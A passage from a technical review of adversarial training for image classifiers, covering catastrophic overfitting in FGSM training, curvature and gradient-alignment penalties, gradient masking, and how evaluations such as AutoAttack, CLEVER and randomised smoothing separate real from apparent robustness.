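| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
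| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training with a random start and a moderate step came within five points of PGD training and took 12 minutes instead of 69. Its robustness can be real. For small MNIST networks, an exact calculation proved that 96.8% of images were safe from perturbations of up to 0.1 after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

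Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to the more varied perturbations it produces. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value up or down by exactly the full budget, so a network might learn to resist only those perturbations. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the perturbations PGD found tended to change pixels by less than the full budget.

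Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD perturbations with every pixel change enlarged to the full budget, which removed the variety in size. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for standard ten-step PGD training, so the variety isn't what matters.

They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With a starting point drawn uniformly from the budget $\epsilon$, a step of size $\alpha$, clipping at the budget and $d$ pixel values, the expected l2 length is at most

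$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so the attack remains effective for longer during training. Training with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, and the version with a random start reached 45.6%. The formula also explains the failure at a step of 16/255. A step that large moves every value to the edge of the budget from any starting point, so the perturbation is as long as plain FGSM's.

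Shortening the perturbation lets training work at larger budgets but does not solve the problem. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

### What changes in the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse in a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A linear loss has an alignment of 1. Within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient nearby.

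The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, where the researchers traced it to a single filter. This filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. On a clean image, its output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off and it had little effect on the gradient. A small amount of noise switched nearly half of them on. As in the opening example, these neurons are inactive at the image and active just beyond it, but here there are many of them. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

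FGSM can fail even when the gradient at the image is not small. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks with masked gradients, including ones trained with FGSM. The loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell just as quickly, so a full FGSM step passes the peak and lands where the loss is low again. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that PGD finds perturbations inside the budget instead of at its edge. Whether the loss starts flat or peaks early, FGSM fails because the gradient at the image does not predict the loss at the end of the step.

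### Later explanations of the collapse

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed that a random start helps a network recover from a collapse instead of preventing it. In a test without random starts, training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. This is consistent with the effect of perturbation length, since a shorter step is also more likely to move an attack in a useful direction after the loss has started to curve.

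*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training images on which the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these images appear before the collapse, so they may be an early sign of the bending. A penalty that discourages them prevents the collapse with little extra computation.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss might as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause, because after the collapse the network trains on images that are hardly adversarial.

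*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify attacked images better than clean ones, as some collapsed networks do.

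Their evidence for a trigger is mixed. The perturbations for different classes were distinct in a stable network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one, so any class pattern there must be weak. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return. Penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable. That remedy fits the four-filter network, in which one filter's weights grew far larger than the rest.

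Most of these accounts suggest that the network bends its loss because doing so lowers the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, questions whether this is true when the bending begins. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, saving the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under the same attack.

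Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way and was no lower at the end, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

But Pan reports that the drift in plain FGSM training also has a consistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. A weak but steady push towards lower loss could explain that bias, and the doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network suggests that the gain becomes substantial later. The measurements rule out a large immediate gain, but not a small one.

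The collapse is also more gradual than it looks. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. Images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first. After the collapse began, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so even some multi-step attacks would not have revealed it.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation images drops. This does not work for plain FGSM training, so Pan combined it with training that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images. The resets reduced the share of these runs that collapsed on CIFAR-10 from half to none, and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

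### Penalising curvature

*CURE*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' own method, penalises curvature directly. Ideally, the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random normal directions $z$. Estimating that average well takes many backward passes. But only a few directions have high curvature, and the gradient tends to point along them, so they use a single direction:

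$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}$$

The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points, even if that gradient is large. In the opening example, the penalty would be large for any step that reaches past the bend. The finite-difference gradient penalty has a milder version of this effect.

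They applied *CURE* for 20 epochs to networks already trained on clean images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and the AutoAttack results that Croce and Hein later obtained for the *CURE* networks.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, *CURE* | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | – |
| WideResNet-28, *CURE* | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
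| WideResNet-28, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | – |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this comparable to adversarial training, which overstates the result, given a gap of seven points on ResNet-18. The robustness is mostly real. AutoAttack lowered the reported figures by less than three points, about as much as it did for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD.

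In Gomes's measurements, a network trained with a strong penalty on the size of the logits' Jacobian at the image had 63.5% clean accuracy and 10.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while a *CURE* network had 77.5% and 33.5%. The training recipes also differed, so the choice of penalty may not account for the whole gap.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the failure of the linear approximation over the whole budget instead of along one short step. For each image, they search for the perturbation at which the approximation is furthest off:

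$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

This is the linear-approximation error for a single image, counting deviations in both directions. Their training loss is

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation they found. The last term penalises the rise in loss that the gradient predicts at that perturbation, so the method controls both the slope and the bending.

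For the cross-entropy, the last term is partly redundant. Qin and colleagues prove that a small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term, provided the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and a particular quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. The cross-entropy is curved as a function of the logits, so when the logits change steeply with the pixels, the loss is curved as a function of the pixels too. For the same reason, the penalty can detect a gradient that is small only because the network is very confident, as in the linear classifier with its output scaled up tenfold.

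The method needs fewer search steps than adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues trained networks adversarially with one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Penalising $\gamma$ alone, with a two-step search, gave 44.5% accuracy.

Their best CIFAR-10 network had 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.81% accuracy at 8/255 under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 49.79% under that attack. Under a weaker, untargeted attack, the adversarially trained network wrongly appeared more robust, with 55.26% against 54.95%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack, and their network was the only one whose reported accuracy did not fall, with a measured accuracy of 52.84%.

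On ImageNet, the network trained with the local linearity penalty had 47.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, both networks had about 6% accuracy under attack, and the penalised one was 13 points less accurate on clean images.

Qin and colleagues also retrained *CURE* with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and a different learning-rate schedule. The retrained network reached 45.43% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 37.57% for the published network. Much of the original gap to adversarial training may therefore have come from the training recipe.

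### Aligning the gradients

Remedies for catastrophic overfitting are numerous. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the size of the attack step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, *GradAlign*, acts on the bending itself by adding a penalty to FGSM training:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\ \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so shrinking them does not reduce it. It also does not make a network robust by itself. Without the FGSM images, it barely improved robustness, because a loss can be almost linear and still steep.

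They compared it with the same FGSM training plus either *CURE* or a penalty on the squared gradient norm. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM and gradient norm | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM and *CURE* | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM and *GradAlign* | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

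At a perturbation budget of 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse. At 16/255, the results for the gradient-norm penalty had a standard deviation of 11 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed, while the two penalties that compare gradients at different points gave consistent results. We would expect this pattern if a small gradient at the image guarantees less as the budget grows.

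The figure for *GradAlign* at 16/255 is too high, however. AutoAttack lowered it from 28.9% to 20.6%, compared with a drop from 47.6% to 44.5% at 8/255. *GradAlign* also takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because it uses double backpropagation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report better results in half the training time from aligning the logits instead of the gradients. They then found that adding noise to the images could replace the alignment.

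Not every network needs such a remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with plain FGSM, and it did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. Adding a random start caused a collapse at 6/255, the opposite of its effect on CIFAR-10. They ran each setup only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin-B also collapsed with a random start, at 4/255.

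### Activations with low curvature

The activation function offers a way to limit bending without a penalty. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$. Its Hessian with respect to the input is

$$W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

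where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The activation's second derivative, $\sigma''$, multiplies every term, so an activation that bends gently keeps the curvature low if the weights stay the same. Training can offset this by enlarging the weights, so the formula alone guarantees nothing. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, however, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was indeed higher for activations that bend more sharply.

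They trained these networks with ten-step PGD, so the problem was the more gradual kind of overfitting, in which robustness keeps rising on training images but declines on test images, rather than catastrophic overfitting. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the test accuracy of the checkpoint that was most robust on validation images. LiSHT is the activation $x\tanh x$.

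| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | not defined at zero | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Lower curvature shrank the robustness gap between training and test images from 45 points to 7, but almost entirely by lowering robustness on the training images. Test robustness at the end of training was about the same for ReLU and SiLU, and ReLU's best checkpoint was slightly better. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, but their best checkpoints both reached about 25.9%. With multi-step adversarial training, a low-curvature activation therefore mainly removes the need to stop training at the right moment.

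## Tests that separate real from apparent robustness

Measuring the input gradient cannot show whether a network is robust. Successful adversarial training makes the gradient small, but a vulnerable network can also have a small gradient if its logits are rescaled or its loss curves sharply. Finlay and Oberman note that several earlier defences tried to make gradients small, and that other researchers later broke them.

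Gomes measured the average l2 norm of the loss gradient in a range of CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them with perturbations of size 8/255. The table gives accuracy under four attacks. SPSA estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs instead of its gradients. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

| Network | Gradient norm | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
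|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.397 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Strong Jacobian penalty | 0.025 | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 0.67 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 0.020 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
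| Gowal and colleagues' network | 0.009 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 0.75 |

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training. Most of the accuracies come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. Four of the networks have gradient norms between 0.020 and 0.025, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 10% to 39%. Gomes treats a large norm as a sign of masking, because a sharp bend near the image produces one. But defensive distillation masks gradients by making most of them vanish, so masking can raise or lower the norm.

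On individual images, the less robust model can have the smaller input gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 whose gradients had an average l1 norm of only 0.03 on the few images where PGD failed, but the model was not robust on those images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 11.78 on the images where PGD failed against it.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

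A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as in catastrophic overfitting. Other defences are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical error or an operation in the defence that has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, its output stays constant between jumps, so backpropagation returns zero. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or network at test time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence processes the image through many rounds of computation. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, only about $10^{-30}$ of it remains.

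Attackers have a general way around each kind of obfuscated gradient. For a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For a stochastic gradient, the attacker averages over many random draws. For a vanishing or exploding gradient, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the search avoids the long computation that makes the gradient vanish or explode.

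Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' perturbation budgets. Accuracy fell to zero for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Three of these accuracies were measured without the adversarial training that the original papers proposed to add. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

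The study lists five signs that an evaluation is unreliable:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks do not.
- Raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

### What the comparisons can miss

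An iterative attack can do everything a single-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Gomes adds the converse warning sign, a large fall in accuracy from FGSM to stronger attacks, which identifies networks that collapsed during FGSM training. But a small fall from FGSM to PGD doesn't show that a network is robust, because extra steps help only if the gradients along the way are informative. Feature Scatter's accuracy falls only 4 points when the attack changes from FGSM to PGD, and then another 28.5 under AutoAttack.

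Comparing white-box attacks with transferred images reveals when a network's own gradients are making the white-box attacks fail, but the result depends on the source network used to create the transferred images. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied networks trained with differential privacy, which clips gradients and adds noise during training to limit what the network reveals about any one training example. Adversarial images transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than the other way round, and better still between private networks. A transfer attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose a poor source network.

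The same study shows why it is useful to test with an attack that doesn't use gradients. Against two private digit classifiers, PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. An earlier study had taken such plateaus as a sign of robustness. Boenisch and colleagues then used the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original using only the predicted labels. Within an l2 distance of 1, it fooled the two private networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, and the ordinary network on 19.1%.

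Gradient-free attacks can fail too, because they must search thousands of dimensions with limited information. SPSA was no more successful than PGD against Adversarial Interpolation, although AutoAttack found errors on many more images. Random sampling is weaker still, because the effects of random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. Finding no errors this way is therefore almost no evidence of robustness.

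A working attack with no limit on the perturbation must reduce accuracy to zero. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, which exposed a fault in the attack. But Feature Scatter and the collapsed network both fell to zero, so passing this test is little evidence that the attack works at small budgets. A loss that is flat near the image can make an attack fail at 8/255 but not at a budget that reaches past the flat part. How quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows can be more informative. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD from 67.5% to 61.5% for Feature Scatter and from 65% to 37% for Gowal and colleagues' network.

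An attack that fools a network on every image can still make it look too robust if the attack uses larger perturbations than necessary. Boenisch and colleagues trained three networks with privacy settings chosen to produce gradient masking, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 20,000 steps. The attack fooled all three on every image, but needed l2 perturbations of 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. The private networks therefore seemed more robust. But the Boundary attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images within a distance of 1.

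Changing the attack's loss function avoids gradients that vanish because the network is very confident. It does not help when the problem is inside the network, such as a rounding step that removes the logits' gradients, because every loss depends on the same logits.

The remaining option is an attack adapted to the particular defence, the kind that broke the defences in the 2018 study. An adapted attack can address any weakness the researcher recognises, but its strength depends on the researcher's skill and effort.

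### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack automates several of these comparisons. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts of the standard version:

- PGD with an automatic step size, raising the cross-entropy.
- The same search aimed at particular wrong classes, using the DLR loss, which rescaling the logits cannot change.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class.
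- The Square attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack combines several attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken the test by tuning it carelessly, and results from different papers are comparable. The combination can find adversarial examples that PGD misses, even on an undefended network. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* compares AutoAttack with 20 runs of PGD, each of 1,000 steps, on an ordinary digit classifier. With perturbations whose l2 norm was a tenth of the image's, PGD succeeded on 9.79% of images and AutoAttack on 28.01%.

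AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence. Three of its four attacks need useful gradients, so if the defence shatters the gradients, only the Square attack is left. AutoAttack gives an automatic warning when it detects signs of an unreliable evaluation, but the researcher still has to find the cause.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their five signs might not cover every case. Later papers still treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values and learns how much to add. The paper that proposed this defence reported none of the five signs.

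Popovic and colleagues combined the defence with adversarial training and compared it with the same training without noise. They ran standard PGD, then PGD with each gradient averaged over several draws of the noise (25 for the ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S, a small transformer). The table shows results on ImageNet at 4/255, with 100 classes for the ResNet-50 and all 1,000 for DeiT-S.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaging |
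|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet-50, one noise level per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, one noise level per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | – |
| DeiT-S, one noise level per layer | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

For the ResNet-50 with one noise level per layer, an apparent gain of 10 points became a loss of 6. The network still had some robustness, probably from the adversarial training, but the noise had added none. The checklist may have missed this because it mostly compares attacks. If noise weakens every attack somewhat, an iterative attack can still beat a single-step one, and a larger budget can still lower accuracy further. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the tests but do not claim that it would catch every case.

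### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes wanted a measure of how much masking a model has, as validation accuracy is used to measure overfitting. The two proposed measures that worked best were the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations and the average cosine between the perturbations at successive steps of PGD, which is low when the attack keeps changing direction. Both fell as the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy grew, and they take much less computation than AutoAttack.

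These cosines measure how well the gradient at the image predicts the direction of a longer attack, which is not the same as robustness. The Jacobian-penalised network in the table has a high cosine of 0.67 but only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its gradients are informative but it is easy to fool. The undefended network has a cosine of 0.06, although PGD fools it easily. The measure also uses PGD as its standard of a good attack, so if PGD fails, a high cosine may only show that two poor attacks move the image in similar directions. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a network known to be robust for comparison.

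### CLEVER and estimated bounds

Unlike an attack, CLEVER tries to estimate a lower limit on robustness. It uses Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which depends on the largest norm of the margin's gradient within some distance of the image. CLEVER estimates this maximum from gradients at random points around the image, using the extreme-value method that Finlay and Oberman later used.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample places a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network:

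$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, this rounds pixel values to the usual 8-bit levels, so the network behaves almost as before. But its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it an excellent score.

CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which do have one. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as we like. They would have to be extremely narrow, because 200,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image contain over 600 million pixel values, and a single value on a ramp could reveal a gradient. Goodfellow's more practical concern is that numerical rounding can hide gradients by accident, which would give the user a high score with no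 warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they compute the score from logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that sampling many points should get past masking close to the image. When rounding turns the function into a staircase, they use Athalye and colleagues' remedy and compute gradients as if the rounding were absent. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. For randomly chosen wrong classes, the average l2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 after reducing pixel values to 3 bits, and 0.278 after JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score.

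This remedy works on the staircase example when the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case and was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed. The remedy also weakens the score's link to a guarantee, because the score now uses the gradients of a network without the rounding. With 3-bit values, changing a pixel from 95 to 96 changes the classifier's input from 64 to 96, so a tiny perturbation can cause a jump that the substitute gradient leaves out.

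Weng and colleagues also proposed a curvature-based version of the score. On a CIFAR-10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, it was higher than the original score for 82% of images, by 58% on average. We could safely use the higher score if both were proven lower bounds, but they are estimates, so the higher one may just contain the larger error.

### Randomised smoothing as a check

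Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can prove a lower limit without using gradients at all. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and let $p$ be a lower confidence limit on the share of copies that get the winning class. If $p$ is more than one half, the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified distance is 0.32. Even if all of 10,000 copies get the same answer, $p$ is only about 0.9993 when we allow a 0.1% chance of error, which limits the distance to 0.80.

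The proof makes no assumptions about how the network works. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud overlaps the original one, and this overlap limits how much the vote can change. Gradient masking, including Goodfellow's staircase, would therefore not invalidate the certificate.

However, the certificate applies only to the vote, so it cannot show that the network is robust without the noise or that the network's gradients are trustworthy. The same limit applies to the certificates that Finlay and Oberman obtained for their penalised network.

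### Gradient penalties under these tests

The penalised Swin-B from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues passes the transfer and larger-budget tests, and stronger versions of AutoAttack hardly change its result. Doubling the steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding untargeted DLR and boundary attacks raised it by 0.08 points.

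They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the budget. The average squared error was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the penalised one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's loss is much closer to linear than the ordinary network's, though random points can miss bends that an attacker would find. Nobody reported an attack designed for the penalised network, but it has no rounding or random component that would be an obvious target.

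Gomes's Jacobian-penalised networks also show little gradient masking. With the strongest penalty, PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM or SPSA does, and AutoAttack lowers it by only another three points. These networks are not very robust, but ordinary attacks are enough to show that. Finlay and Oberman's networks are a less clear case, because attacks that do not rely on the gradient near the image sometimes did better than PGD.

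### Compression as a defence

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that tries to remove the perturbation by compressing and reconstructing an image before classifying it. The table shows ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 for a ResNet-50 behind several compression models. In the second column of results, the attacker ignores the compression. In the third and fifth, PGD uses the gradient through the compression, and in the fourth, it uses the gradient of another network trained to imitate the compression.

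| Compression | Clean | Ignored | True gradient, 10 steps | Imitation | True gradient, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% | 78.9% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, less realistic | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| CRDR, more realistic | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% | 19.2% |

Hyperprior masks its gradients almost completely. An attack that uses these gradients has no effect, but one that ignores the compression does considerable damage. Räber and colleagues confirmed the masking by replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers, which barely changed the attack's results.

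CRDR can make its reconstructions more or less realistic by varying how much plausible fine detail it invents. The realistic version is harder to attack, and Räber and colleagues attribute this to realism instead of gradient masking. As evidence, attacks work better with the true gradient than with the imitation, and a 400-step attack with a budget of 16/255 reduces accuracy to 1.3%. They argue that robustness at small budgets is more likely to be genuine when the defence fails at large ones, but a masked network can also fail at large budgets.

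The main comparison used ten attack steps, which was too few. With 400 steps, the realistic version's accuracy at 4/255 fell by about half. For both versions of CRDR, the loss around attacked images also varied about six times as much as without compression, so some masking probably remains. The realistic version still does better under the longer attack, but 19.2% is only an upper estimate. Placing realistic CRDR in front of 11 leading *RobustBench* models lowered the accuracy of all 11, so it does not add protection to networks that are already robust.

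### Training without input gradients

The 2026 method trains without input gradients, but the resulting network could still have misleading input gradients. Its MNIST classifier kept 94.94% accuracy under AutoAttack with l2 perturbations of up to 7.5% of the image vector's length. Accuracy was 97.28% on adversarial images transferred from a second network trained the same way, and 98.47% on those transferred from an undefended network. The paper takes the fact that AutoAttack reduced accuracy the most as evidence against gradient masking.

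The transfer test is weaker than it looks, because a second network with the same training might mask its gradients in the same way, and an undefended network is often a poor source of images for attacking a robust one. The paper's PGD-trained networks might have been better sources, but it reports no transfer from them. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free search, so it could fool the network more often than the transferred images even if the gradients were masked. The AutoAttack result is better evidence of robustness, and so is the steady fall in accuracy to 60.33% when the perturbation budget doubles. PGD training with 40 steps kept 76.03% accuracy at that larger budget.
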